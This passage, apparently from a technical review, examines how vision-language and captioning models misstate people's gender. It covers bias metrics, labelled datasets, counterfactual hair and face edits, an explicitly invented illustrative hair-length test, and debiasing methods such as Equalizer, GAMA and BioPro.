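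Confusing the two people could explain many of these errors. A model that recognised everyone's gender but picked one of the two people at random would get half of the mixed pairs wrong, or roughly 25% of all two-person photographs. All six models had lower error rates than that. But random confusion would affect men and women equally, so it can't explain the large gaps between them.

One possible explanation is that models tend to use one pronoun when the picture contains both genders. A model that always answered "his" for mixed pairs and was right about all the others would be wrong about no men and about half the women, a gap of around −50 points. MiniCPM-o comes close, with errors on 0.79% of the men and 46.15% of the women. Phi-3.5-vision shows roughly the reverse, with 42.06% and 6.15%. The published results don't separate mixed pairs from same-gender pairs, so they can't show whether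 this explanation is right.

It also can't be the whole explanation, because both models leaned the same way when only one person was visible. MiniCPM-o chose "his" for more than a quarter of the women pictured alone, but stated the wrong gender for fewer than 1% of the women in COCO. It stated a gender for 94% of the COCO women, so neutral captions don't explain the difference. The unusual prompt format is a more likely reason. The prompt gave only the start of a sentence, with no instruction, and adding two completed examples cut the model's error rate on women pictured alone to 0.6%. The occupation in the sentence may also suggest a pronoun before the model takes the picture into account.

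Neutral captions probably matter more for Phi-3.5-vision. It stated a gender for only 21% of people in COCO, so the pronoun test could expose a gender bias that rarely showed in its captions. Like the forced-choice prompt, the pronoun test doesn't estimate how often the model's ordinary captions would be wrong.

### Guessing gender from the rest of a caption

A caption can reveal someone's gender without any of the words on these lists. In "a person in a suit speaking into a microphone", the suit suggests a man. In 2022, Yusuke Hirota, Yuta Nakashima and Noa Garcia proposed LIC (leakage for image captioning), a measure of such clues.

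The researchers first hide every gendered word, so that "a woman holding her handbag" becomes "a [hidden] holding [hidden] handbag". They then train a text classifier to predict the perceived gender label from the remaining words. The classifier's accuracy on the captioning model's captions is called LIC_M. With equal numbers of men and women, random guessing would give 50%, so a higher figure means the captioning model describes men and women differently.

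Some difference is to be expected, because photographs of men and women do show different things. In the images from Conceptual Captions that Garcia and colleagues annotated, 26.9% of the men but only 5.1% of the women were doing sports. Accurate captions would reflect that. The researchers therefore train another classifier on human captions of the images and subtract its accuracy, LIC_D:

LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D

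If the classifier predicts gender correctly for 70% of the human captions and 78% of the model's, LIC is 8 points. The positive value means the model's captions contain stronger clues to gender than the human ones.

Garcia and colleagues applied the measure to two captioning models trained on Conceptual Captions. They also counted captions that stated the wrong gender:

| Model | LIC_M | LIC | Wrong gender |
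|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 74.7% | 2.0 | 4.3% |
| ClipCap | 76.7% | 2.7 | 7.9% |

The classifier could guess gender from the human captions about 73 to 74% of the time, so most of the clues were already there. The researchers conclude that both models amplify bias, but the evidence is fairly weak. They trained each classifier ten times from different random starting points, and the standard deviation of LIC_M across runs was 3.7 points for OFA and 1.8 for ClipCap. The reported amplification is therefore no larger than this variation for OFA, and only slightly larger for ClipCap.

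LIC doesn't measure misassignment. If a model called every woman "man" but otherwise described the pictures exactly as people do, its LIC would be zero, because gendered words are hidden from the classifier. A model that always got gender right could still have a high LIC if it mentioned handbags mainly for women. LIC also depends on which words are hidden. Garcia and colleagues' list includes "cowboy" but not "businessman", so the classifier could learn gender directly from "businessman".

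### What the datasets record

The labels behind these measures come from different sources. COCO has two sets of gender labels, one that a program derived from the captions and a later one from paid online workers. Garcia and colleagues collected the PHASE labels for Conceptual Captions. FACET, from Meta, and MIAP, from Google, are larger datasets built to test how fairly vision models treat different groups of people.

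| Dataset | Size | Who assigned gender | Categories | Hair or clothing recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, caption labels | 33,889 images | A program, from human captions | male, female | No |
| COCO, worker labels | 15,762 images, 28,315 people | Online workers | male, female, unsure | No |
| VisoGender | 690 images | The researchers | masculine, feminine | No |
| PHASE | 18,889 images, 35,347 people | Three online workers per person | man, woman, unsure | No |
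| FACET | About 32,000 images, 50,000 people | Expert annotators | masculine, feminine, non-binary, unknown | Hair colour and type, facial hair, headwear |
| MIAP | About 100,000 images | Human annotators | predominantly masculine, predominantly feminine, unknown | No |

Labels taken from captions can repeat the caption writers' guesses. PHASE's annotators saw only the part of the picture with the person in it, so a kitchen or a snowboard in the background had less influence on the label, but they could still see the person's hair and clothes. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that their VisoGender labels rest on cues such as facial features, stereotypical clothing and hair, so annotators and models can make the same mistakes.

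All three PHASE workers agreed on gender for 92.5% of the people in the training images, but they agreed on skin tone, which had six types to choose from, for only 27.1%. The gender labels are therefore consistent, though not necessarily correct. The choice of images also helped agreement. Garcia and colleagues used software to find people and dropped any region smaller than 5,000 pixels (about 70 by 70), which removed many distant figures whose gender would have been harder to see.

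None of these datasets records hair length. FACET comes closest, but it labels hair only by type, such as straight, curly or bald. Their error rates for men therefore can't show how often models misstate the gender of men with long hair.

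## Testing one cue at a time, and why benchmarks mislead

Comparing a model's error rates on ordinary photographs of long-haired and short-haired men can't by itself show that long hair leads the model to call men women. The two groups may also differ in their clothes, age and surroundings, and in how often they face the camera.

Suppose a model ignores hair. It writes "woman" for 10% of men who have their backs to the camera and for 1% of men who face it (the numbers are invented). If 60% of the long-haired men in the collection have their backs to the camera, but only 10% of the short-haired men do, the error rate will be 6.4% for long-haired men and 1.9% for short-haired men. Long hair would seem to more than triple the risk of an error, even though the difference comes entirely from which way the men are facing.

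Comparing only men who face the same way would remove that difference but leave the others. Someone would also have to label every feature that might matter, starting with hair length.

### How a blurred background changes a bias score

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined how much these other features affect benchmark results. They used photographs from FACET, MIAP, PHASE and COCO-gender, the set of COCO images that paid workers labeled by gender. Like Meister and colleagues, they trained classifiers to predict the gender label from one kind of information at a time. The sets had equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would be right half the time.

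A list of the objects that software detected in the picture alone gave 76.3% accuracy on COCO-gender and 71 to 81% on the other three. The background alone, with the person blacked out, gave 58 to 66%. The detected objects include clothes, such as a skirt and a shoe in one example, so the 76.3% combines appearance cues with context cues.

They then tested whether such features influence the scores that people use to compare models. They asked six vision-language models 81 questions about the personality, skills and suitable jobs of the people in the photographs. One question was "Is this person selfish?", and the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "unsure". The bias score is the percentage of "yes" answers for men minus the percentage for women, so a negative score means a higher percentage for women.

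Next, they altered the photographs slightly, for example by blurring the background or blacking out 10% of the objects, and calculated the score again. If M is the original score and M′ the new one, the relative change is

Δ = 100 × |(M − M′) / M|

A score that falls from 4 points to 3 has changed by 25%. On COCO-gender, a weak background blur changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 165.84%. The underlying scores, which *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* gives in an appendix, put that figure in perspective:

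| Model | Original score (points) | After weak blur | Difference | Published relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | −1.13 | −3.01 | 1.88 | 166% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | −0.92 | −2.53 | 1.61 | 175% |
| EAGLE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | 2.80 | 2.56 | 0.24 | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | −3.69 | −3.88 | 0.19 | 6% |
| InternVL2.5 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | left out |

The last four models' scores all changed by about 0.2 points, but their relative changes range from 6% to 39% because the formula divides by the original score. InternVL2.5's change would have been 200%. Hirota and colleagues left out scores below half a point to avoid such inflated percentages, but a score just above that limit still inflates the result. LLaVA-OneVision's 1.88-point change would have been only 51% if it had started from LLaVA-1.5's score.

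The blur nearly tripled the scores of LLaVA-OneVision and mPLUG-Owl3. In a check of strongly altered images, people's answers about gender still matched the original labels at least 99.5% of the time. The reason for the models' higher scores is less clear, because the blur removes information about the setting but also makes a snapshot look like a professional portrait, which could itself affect answers about someone's character or job.

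Small starting values are less of a problem in the results for CLIP and similar models. Hirota and colleagues measured how unevenly these models returned images of men and women for a search such as "a photo of a doctor". The original scores were well above zero, and weak blur still changed them by 4 to 43%.

Small alterations also changed which models looked least biased. On FACET, Qwen2-VL had the lowest score of the five models compared, but the second highest after the researchers blacked out some of the objects. The original ranking was fragile, though, because the three lowest scores were within 0.07 points of each other (0.65, 0.68 and 0.72).

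Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score with its sensitivity to such alterations. In their example, a model whose score of 0.05 changes by 10% is more reliably unbiased than one whose score of 0.03 changes by 50%. But a 50% increase would raise 0.03 only to 0.045, still below 0.05. Reporting the absolute change in the score would avoid this confusion.

These scores all come from questions about traits and jobs, so none of them measures how often a model misstates a person's gender. A model could change many of its answers after the blur and still use the same gendered word for each person as before. The 165.84% figure is evidence that a benchmark score can depend on the background, but not that blurring makes a model more likely to call a woman a man.

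### Changing the hair in 160 celebrity photographs

A more direct approach is to test a model on a counterfactual image pair, which is two versions of the same picture meant to differ in only one feature, so that any change in the model's output must come from that feature. Balakrishnan and colleagues used generated faces for this, and two later studies used real photographs.

For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, researchers chose 160 celebrity photographs from CelebA, 40 each of blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men. To lengthen someone's hair, they painted rough strokes in the hair colour where they wanted more hair. To shorten it, they painted over the hair in the background colour. An image generator then turned the strokes into a realistic picture.

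The models were classifiers, and their task was to decide whether the person had blond hair. The researchers counted how often the answer changed between the two versions:

rate of flipped predictions = pairs with different answers / all pairs

For an ordinary classifier, the rate was 15.27%, or about 24 of the 160 pairs. Hair length shouldn't affect whether someone is blond, so the classifier had apparently learned to associate hair length with blondness. That is plausible, because most blond people in CelebA are women.

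The edits may also have changed the hair's colour. A stroke that was too light could make brown hair look blond, and a short haircut leaves less blond hair to see. Redrawing the hair at its original length would have shown how many changed answers came from the editing, but the researchers don't report such a control. They also don't report how many answers changed in each direction, or separate rates for women and men.

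The researchers trained a second classifier to give the same answer when an edit changed a person's apparent sex. Its answers changed in only 2.53% of such pairs, compared with 10.26% for the ordinary classifier. But when the edit changed hair length, its answers changed in 20.37% of pairs, five percentage points more than the ordinary classifier's. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer use one cue relies more on another. A third training method, which also had the model imitate the ordinary classifier, lowered this rate for hair to 10.85%.

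### Changing only the face

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* takes the opposite approach, changing the face and keeping the hair, clothes and setting as constant as possible. The researchers started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They used Google's Nano Banana Pro, an image editor that follows written instructions, to make ten versions of each photograph, one for every combination of five racial groups and two genders. This produced 480 images.

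In one task, the researchers had models compare two versions of the same photograph and choose who seemed to earn more, who seemed better educated or whom they would feel more comfortable asking for directions. In the other tasks, the models estimated one person's salary and education, or recommended a salary after reading a short biography. The researchers did not ask the models to describe the person or state a gender.

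The models tended to choose the male version for income and the female version for directions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-VL all put men in higher salary brackets than women, but which gender they rated as more educated varied by model. A different face was therefore enough to change a model's judgment of someone in the same clothes and setting. The results don't show whether the models would have written "man" or "woman" for each version, or how they would have resolved a conflict between the face and the hair.

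The instructions allowed changes to the hairstyle and accessories, so the edits weren't always limited to the face. On average, pixels changed about six times as much inside the face area as outside it, but the outside average includes large areas of unchanged background, so it could hide a new haircut. The person's expression also differed from the usual one for that photograph in 12% of the versions.

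Another problem with keeping the body and clothes fixed is that a feminine face may end up on a masculine-looking body. To check the effect of this, the researchers separated versions whose gender matched the original photograph from those whose gender didn't. The men's estimated salaries were 11.2% higher than the women's when the gender matched and 14.8% higher when it didn't, so the mismatch may have widened the gap but did not create it.

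The choice of editor seems to have mattered more. The researchers remade the edited versions of 12 photographs with an OpenAI editor and repeated the salary and education questions. The gender gap in salary had the same direction with both editors in every occupation they could compare for GPT-5, but in only half of them for Gemini and Qwen. With two photographs per occupation, some disagreement is likely by chance, but the test gives little assurance that a gap found with one editor would appear with another.

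### What else an editor changes

Accidental changes are common with current editors. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) tested six editors on celebrity faces and found an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Most came from requests about hair. For example, several editors changed the hair colour when the instruction mentioned only the style.

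The true number of changes that could affect a gender test is probably higher, because the count covers hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and the direction of the head, but not makeup or the shape of the face. If an editor added lipstick along with long hair, the count would not include the lipstick, even though it might be the reason a model then wrote "woman".

All six editors also made more unrequested changes to pictures of men than of women, and to pictures of older people than of younger ones. In a hair test, this could make a model look more sensitive to men's hair than to women's only because the men's pictures had changed more.

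One remedy is to restrict which parts of a photograph the editor can change. In *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024) used software to find the visible skin and let the generator repaint only that area, leaving hair and clothes alone. A hair test could instead protect the face, body and clothes, though not completely, because long hair has to cover part of the neck and shoulders.

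People or software can also check the edited pictures. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) describes separate scores for whether the requested edit worked and whether it changed the person's apparent gender. A hair test needs both checks, because a model would seem more robust than it is if the edit barely lengthened the hair, and less robust than it is if the edit also softened the jaw.

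### An illustrative test of hair length

The following illustrative design shows how a test of a captioning model could deal with these problems. All the results are invented.

The researchers recruit 240 men and 240 women who agree to the use of their photographs and state their own gender. Some photographs show the person from the front and others from behind. An editor makes two versions of each picture, one with hair ending above the ears and one with hair reaching below the shoulders. Both versions are edited, so signs of editing can't distinguish long hair from short. The editor can change only the hair and the area the longer hair would cover, and the instructions specify the hair colour.

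Human raters then look at both versions of each pair with a grey shape over the hair, large enough to hide either length, and say whether the person looks like a man, looks like a woman or could be either. If the answers differ between the two versions, something other than the hair has changed the perceived gender, and the researchers discard the pair. They also discard pairs with visible changes to the makeup, clothes or background. Suppose 200 pairs remain for each gender.

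Other raters each see one version of the complete picture, with the hair visible, and record the gender they perceive. The researchers don't discard any pairs at this stage, because doing so could remove the cases where hair misleads most.

The model captions each version in a new chat, using greedy decoding so that random sampling can't change the words. The neutral prompt is "Describe this image in one sentence." The forced-choice prompt is "Is this person a man or a woman?", and the researchers reverse the order of "man" and "woman" for half the pairs. They sort the captions with a word list like Xiang and colleagues' list, but they read any caption that contains both male and female words instead of automatically counting it as an error.

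For the 200 men, the neutral prompt might produce these results:

| | Long hair: "man" | Long hair: "woman" | Long hair: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hair: "man" | 118 | 16 | 14 | 148 |
| Short hair: "woman" | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Short hair: neutral | 8 | 5 | 33 | 46 |
| Total | 128 | 24 | 48 | 200 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which one gendered word replaces the other. It needs a separate figure for each direction:

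"man" to "woman" with longer hair: 16/200 = 8%

"woman" to "man" with longer hair: 2/200 = 1%

Longer hair mostly shifts the captions towards "woman", which a combined rate of 9% would not show. The flip rate also leaves out the five men whose captions went from neutral to "woman". The misassignment rate includes them, and it rises from 3% with short hair (6 men captioned as women) to 12% with long hair (24 men).

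To judge whether chance could explain the increase, the researchers look at the pairs in which only one version was wrong. Here, 21 men were misassigned only with long hair and 3 only with short hair. The difference between the error rates is

(21 − 3) / 200 = 9 percentage points

If hair length had no effect, each of these 24 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 3 would occur only about three times in 10,000 (McNemar's test). The effect is clear, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 4 to 14 points.

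The same comparison works for women and for the forced choice:

| Group and prompt | Wrong only with short hair | Wrong only with long hair | Wrong with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, description | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| Women, description | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| Men, forced choice | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| Women, forced choice | 31 | 5 | 7 |

Short hair raises the error rate for women by 7 points in the descriptions and 13 points in the forced choice. Long hair raises it for men by 9 and 13 points. In this example, the neutral captions hide part of the effect of hair, more so for women than for men. The same 200 men appear in both prompts, so the researchers shouldn't combine the results as if they had tested 400 men.

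Researchers also need a control for the editing. They have the editor redraw each man's short hair at the same length, then compare the two short-haired versions. Suppose that two men are captioned as women only in the first version and three only in the second. Redrawing the hair then changes a few captions, but it doesn't shift them towards "woman" as longer hair does.

The raters' answers with the hair visible help to explain the 21 errors that occurred only with long hair. Suppose most raters also took 9 of these men for women but recognised the other 12 as men. For the 9, the model made the same mistake as most raters. For the 12, it missed or gave too little weight to something most raters could see. All 21 captions are wrong by the men's own account, but improving the model's recognition is more likely to correct the 12 than the 9.

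Finally, the researchers separate the men who face the camera from those who don't:

| | Men | Wrong only with short hair | Wrong only with long hair | Increase in error rate with long hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 140 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 points |
| Back to the camera | 60 | 1 | 15 | 23.3 points |

Chance could easily produce a split of 6 to 2, but not one of 15 to 1. A test that used only portraits might have found no clear effect of hair, even though the same model misdescribed many of the men who had their backs to the camera, like the one on the pier.

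## Training and prompting models to look at the person

Captioning models can be trained to judge gender from the person rather than from a kitchen or a snowboard. The first major method for doing this was Equalizer, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2018. They further trained the *Show and Tell* model, which had already been trained on COCO, with two extra penalties, one for when the person in the picture is hidden and one for when the person is visible.

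### Equalizer's two penalties

COCO includes the outline of each person in its photographs. To hide someone, the researchers filled the outline with the picture's average colour and left the scene as it was. Nothing in such a picture should favour "man" or "woman", so the first penalty, the appearance confusion loss, is the difference between their probabilities:

confusion loss = |p(woman | masked image) − p(man | masked image)|

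It applies only where the human caption has "man" or "woman". For all other words, the model still learns to match the human caption, so it can keep mentioning the snowboard.

The second penalty, the confident loss, uses the original picture. If the human caption has "woman", the penalty is

confident loss = p(man | image) / (p(woman | image) + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the caption has "man", the two probabilities swap places. Training then minimises the sum

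total loss = caption loss + 10 × confusion loss + confident loss

Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a snowboard. With the woman hidden, the model gives "man" a probability of 0.5 and "woman" 0.1 (invented numbers). The confusion loss is 0.4, which adds 4 to the total. With the woman visible, the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3 (an example from Burns and colleagues). The confident loss is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the probabilities of "woman" and "man" were reversed, the confident loss would be 2.5.

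Both penalties allow neutral words, but neither requires them. The confident loss is also 0.4 when "woman" has a probability of 0.05 and "man" has 0.02, which leaves up to 0.93 for "person". The confusion loss is zero when "man" and "woman" both have a probability of 0.05, but also when both have 0.45. In the second case, a tiny difference between them decides which word the caption uses. This may be why Equalizer still wrote 1.98 captions with male words for every one with female words when the people were hidden. Without the confusion loss, the ratio was 3.45.

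### Fewer women described as men

Burns and colleagues compared Equalizer with *Show and Tell* trained further on the same images without the new penalties, and with two simpler remedies. One test set had about three images of men for each image of a woman, and a balanced set had 500 of each. The last column shows how far the ratio of female to male captions was from the correct ratio in the balanced set:

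| Version | Error rate, 3:1 set | Error rate, balanced set | Ratio off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training only | 12.83% | 19.30% | 0.51 |
| Equal numbers of women and men in training | 12.85% | 18.30% | 0.47 |
| Gendered words weighted ten times | 13.56% | 16.30% | 0.35 |
| Confusion loss only | 9.62% | 13.90% | 0.40 |
| Confident loss only | 7.57% | 10.10% | 0.26 |
| Equalizer (both) | 7.02% | 8.10% | 0.13 |

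A correct model would write about as many captions with female words as with male words for the balanced set. The model given only further training wrote roughly 49 with female words for every 100 with male words, and Equalizer wrote about 87.

Nearly all of the improvement was for women, as the results for the 3:1 set show:

| | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
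|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training only | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

Neutral captions explain only part of the drop in errors on women. Among captions of women that stated a gender, the share that were wrong fell from 42% to 18%. For men, Equalizer mostly replaced correct gendered words with neutral ones, and the share of gendered captions that were wrong rose slightly, from 5% to 7%. Burns and colleagues consider a model fairer when its results for women and men are more alike, which Equalizer achieved partly by stating men's gender less often.

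The gains in *Women also Snowboard* also varied by scene. Errors fell from 27.7% to 18.1% in pictures with kitchens and from 30.3% to 17.6% in pictures with umbrellas. But errors rose from 7.2% to 11.3% for baseball and from 7.3% to 8.1% for snowboards.

Heat maps suggest that Equalizer relied somewhat more on the person. For images of men, the most influential point fell on the person 45% of the time, up from 34%. With a second method, which hides one square of the picture at a time, the figure rose from 40% to 51%. Even after training, the most influential point was outside the person in about half of these pictures.

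### From the snowboard to the hair

Equalizer's masks cover the whole person, including hair and clothes, so its training treats all of these as proper evidence of gender. Tang and colleagues' attention-guided model uses the same assumption. Burns and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that Equalizer can infer gender from clothing such as dresses, which may not be appropriate for every use.

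The confident loss can even strengthen a wrong guess. If every COCO worker who stated a gender took a long-haired man for a woman, his training label is "woman", and the loss penalises the model for giving "man" a high probability.

Ignoring the scene can also turn a correct caption into a wrong one. In the earlier example, 70% of women and 5% of men had long hair, and there were two men for every woman. Suppose that men are ten times as likely as women to be on a snowboard, whatever their hair length. Among long-haired snowboarders, there would be 7 women for every 10 men. A model that used both cues would write "man" for all 17 and be wrong about the 7 women. A model trained to ignore the snowboard would rely on hair alone, so it would write "woman" for all 17 and be wrong about the 10 men. It would still write "man" for short-haired women on snowboards because of their hair.

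Real photographs often also show a face, which would correct many of these captions. It is unknown how often this kind of training replaces a guess from the scene with a guess from the hair. Burns and colleagues did not test hair, and no published study appears to have compared a model's errors on long-haired men before and after such training.

### Describing the whole picture first

Later methods lowered the error rate further. In *Think Before You Act*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest that models make mistakes because they focus on a few prominent details too early and fill in the rest from learned associations. Their system, GAMA, therefore uses two models. The first is trained to describe the whole image at length while obscuring gender. The second writes the caption from the image and this description.

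The first model learned from about 507,000 picture descriptions, which people gave while moving a mouse over the parts they were describing. For part of the training, the researchers replaced gendered words with a placeholder. They also trained the model to keep its internal vectors close to a version without gender information.

On 10,780 COCO images, GAMA stated the wrong gender in 3.4% of captions, compared with 8.1% for Equalizer and 5.9% for a version of Tang and colleagues' model. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (2023) introduced LIBRA, a separate model that rewrites finished captions. Error rates with LIBRA ranged from 3.9% to 5.7%, depending on which captioning model it corrected. These systems use different underlying models, and the comparison doesn't show how often each wrote neutral captions, so the debiasing methods may not account for all of the differences.

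GAMA's own variants suggest that obscuring gender was not what reduced the errors:

| Version of GAMA | Wrong gender |
|---|---|
| Full system | 3.4% |
| Without the part that obscures gender | 3.1% |
| One stage only | 3.6% |
| First stage writes a short caption instead of a long description | 4.1% |

The error rate was slightly lower without the part that obscures gender. That part only reduced the share of first-stage descriptions containing gendered words from 62% to 56%, but it did reduce other clues to gender in the captions, as measured by LIC. The long description seems to have helped more with misassignment, though the differences in error rate are all below one percentage point.

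On VisoGender's pronoun test, versions of GAMA trained for image search were right 81 to 82% of the time, slightly less often than the captioning models BLIP-2 and GIT, which were right 84% of the time. The difference in accuracy between women and men pictured alone was 4 to 6 percentage points for GAMA and 7 to 9 for the other two.

*See or Guess* (2024) reports a smaller gain from a training method that uses altered images. In one test, the training captions mentioned men about five times as often as women. An ordinary BLIP model then described 283 of 2,034 women as men, compared with 270 for the better of two versions of the method. On altered test images, the number fell from 778 to 697. These figures cover only women, so a model could also improve on them just by writing "woman" more often.

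### Example captions in the prompt

Retraining isn't possible for someone who only has access to a finished model, but they can put example pictures and captions in the prompt. As mentioned earlier, Xiang and colleagues found that examples of one gender tend to increase errors on the other. In captions, the effect was clearest for Phi-3.5-vision. In this table, the error rates for men with examples follow from the published gaps:

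| Examples in the prompt | Errors on men | Errors on women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Eight of men | 0.37% | 2.25% |
| Eight of women | 2.93% | 0.79% |

With examples, the two error rates for women differed by 1.46 points, the largest difference among the six models. Qwen3-VL, which made very few errors on either gender, did not show the pattern in its captions.

With four examples of men and four of women in the prompt, Phi-3.5-vision's error rate gap was −0.75 points, compared with −0.09 without examples, so balancing the examples did not fully solve the problem. One reason may be that the examples taught the model to imitate COCO captions. Without examples, it stated gender 21% of the time. With them, its captions were about half as long and it probably stated gender more often, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

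Choosing examples that resemble the test picture did not help either. The collection of possible examples had 538 images of men and 267 of women, so this method mostly selected images of men. Phi-3.5-vision's gap was about −2.3 points, larger than the −1.88 points with examples of men only. Selecting from a balanced collection removed only part of the bias.

When Phi-3.5-vision had to choose between "his" and "her" for workers pictured with another person, it chose wrongly for 67.5% of the men after eight examples of women, but for only 9.4% after eight examples of men. MiniCPM-o's gap for people pictured alone went from −27.5 points without examples to +27.2 with eight examples of women. This is probably because the eight examples all contained the same pronoun in the same position, so the model could continue the pattern without relying much on the picture.

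When models answered questions about images instead, the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference. Xiang and colleagues conclude that it matters only when the answer contains gendered language.

As a remedy, they kept the example captions but replaced the photographs with images generated from those captions. They used two image generators, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The table shows some of the best and worst results. It gives the size of the gap in percentage points, whichever gender had more errors, and counts only captions that stated a gender:

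| Model and examples | Photographs | FLUX | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision, eight women | 2.53 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Idefics3, four men | 2.82 | 2.40 | 2.55 |
| Idefics3, eight women | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL, eight men | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| MiniCPM-o, four men | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Generated images narrowed the gap for Phi-3.5-vision in every setting, but most of it remained. They made no difference or did slight harm for Idefics3 with eight examples of women and for Qwen3-VL with eight examples of men. MiniCPM-o had no gap with four examples, and the generated images introduced a tiny one.

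Most models also stated gender less often with generated examples. Counting only gendered captions doesn't fully correct for this, and a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors.

### Changing gender information inside the model

Other methods change the model's internal vectors while it processes a picture. Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, say that captioning models tend to associate long hair with "female", but they don't test hair separately. Their method, SFID, first trains a classifier to predict gender from the vectors of face images. It then finds the 50 numbers in each vector that are most useful for that prediction, and replaces them with averages from faces the classifier labeled with low confidence.

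This made little difference to how often captions gave the wrong gender. The error rate fell from 1.15% to 0.92% for BLIP and from 2.10% to 2.07% for another model, ClipCap. Both changes are well within the margins of error.

One reason may be that the edit leaves most of the gender information in place. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced 100 of the 512 numbers in CLIP's image vectors in the same way. A simple classifier could still predict gender from the edited vectors with 94.0% accuracy, down from 94.7%. Removing ten directions from the vectors lowered accuracy to 59%, but the researchers did not test the effect on captions.

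Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BioPro*, tested such a method on captions. They used pairs of generated images that differed mainly in the person's gender, with 5,000 images per gender, to find the two directions along which the model's vectors changed most. They then removed both directions from a picture's vectors, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues did with a single direction. BioPro removes them only if the gender signal is weak, so captions of people whose gender is clear should stay the same.

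The test used COCO images that annotators had labelled either with a gender or as "unsure", for example because the person was seen from behind. The table shows how often the captions stated a gender:

| | Unsure | Gender labelled |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.2% | 80.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with BioPro | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 15.9% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with BioPro | 12.3% | 64.1% |

BioPro removed gendered words from about 13% of LLaVA-1.5's captions for unclear pictures, where annotators could not tell the person's gender, and from about 12% of its captions for clear ones. There were about three times as many clear pictures, so BioPro removed more gendered words from their captions overall. Instructing the model not to assign a gender in unclear pictures prevented slightly more guesses than BioPro but also removed more gendered words from captions of clear pictures. LIBRA raised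 the share of unclear pictures with gendered captions from 36% to 64%.

Lin and colleagues measured whether a caption stated a gender, but not whether that gender was correct. BioPro's selection step has a similar limitation because it depends on how strong the gender signal is. If a man's long hair seen from behind produces a strong "female" signal, BioPro treats his gender as clear and leaves the wrong word in the caption.

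In *ViD*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) change a model's attention so that its words depend more on the image and less on associations learned from text. They report that LLaVA's score on COCO rose from 0.67 to almost 1, where 1 is supposed to mean the least bias. But their formula gives a caption 0 for the right gender and 1 for the wrong one, so a score near 1 would mean that almost every gendered caption was wrong. The score may be meant to measure accuracy, but as published it can't be used as an error rate.

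*ViD* also reports a test on FACET, in which a bias score for combinations of occupation, skin tone and hair fell from 0.257 to 0.230 (lower is better). FACET doesn't record hair length, so the score could have improved without any change for long-haired men.

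## Leaving gender out of the description

The caption "a person standing on a pier" can't misstate anyone's gender. If a developer removed gendered words from every caption, both the reveal rate and the error rate would fall to zero. The main argument for doing this is that appearance is a poor guide to some people's gender, and the main objection is that people who can't see the picture would get less information.

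### People who stated their own gender

Most benchmarks use perceived gender labels, so they can't show how often a model contradicts how people describe their own gender. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) measured this for face classifiers in *How Computers See Gender*. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own posts. Every photograph was clear and showed one person, with at least three quarters of the face visible.

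The researchers ran the photographs through four commercial services. They counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman:

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
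| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #nonbinary, #agender, #genderqueer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The services were wrong about 29.5% of the photographs tagged #transman, roughly twelve times their error rate for #man. The zeros occurred because the services were designed to give only two possible answers.

The study didn't record hair length, so it can't show how much hair contributed to these errors. But it describes one trans man with long wavy hair, winged eyeliner and red lipstick. Microsoft's image-labelling tool, which lists words for what it detects in a picture, returned "woman" for him, and Google's returned "lady". The makeup may have mattered as much as the hair. These cues didn't always decide the label. Microsoft's tool returned "boy" for a blonde trans woman in bright lipstick.

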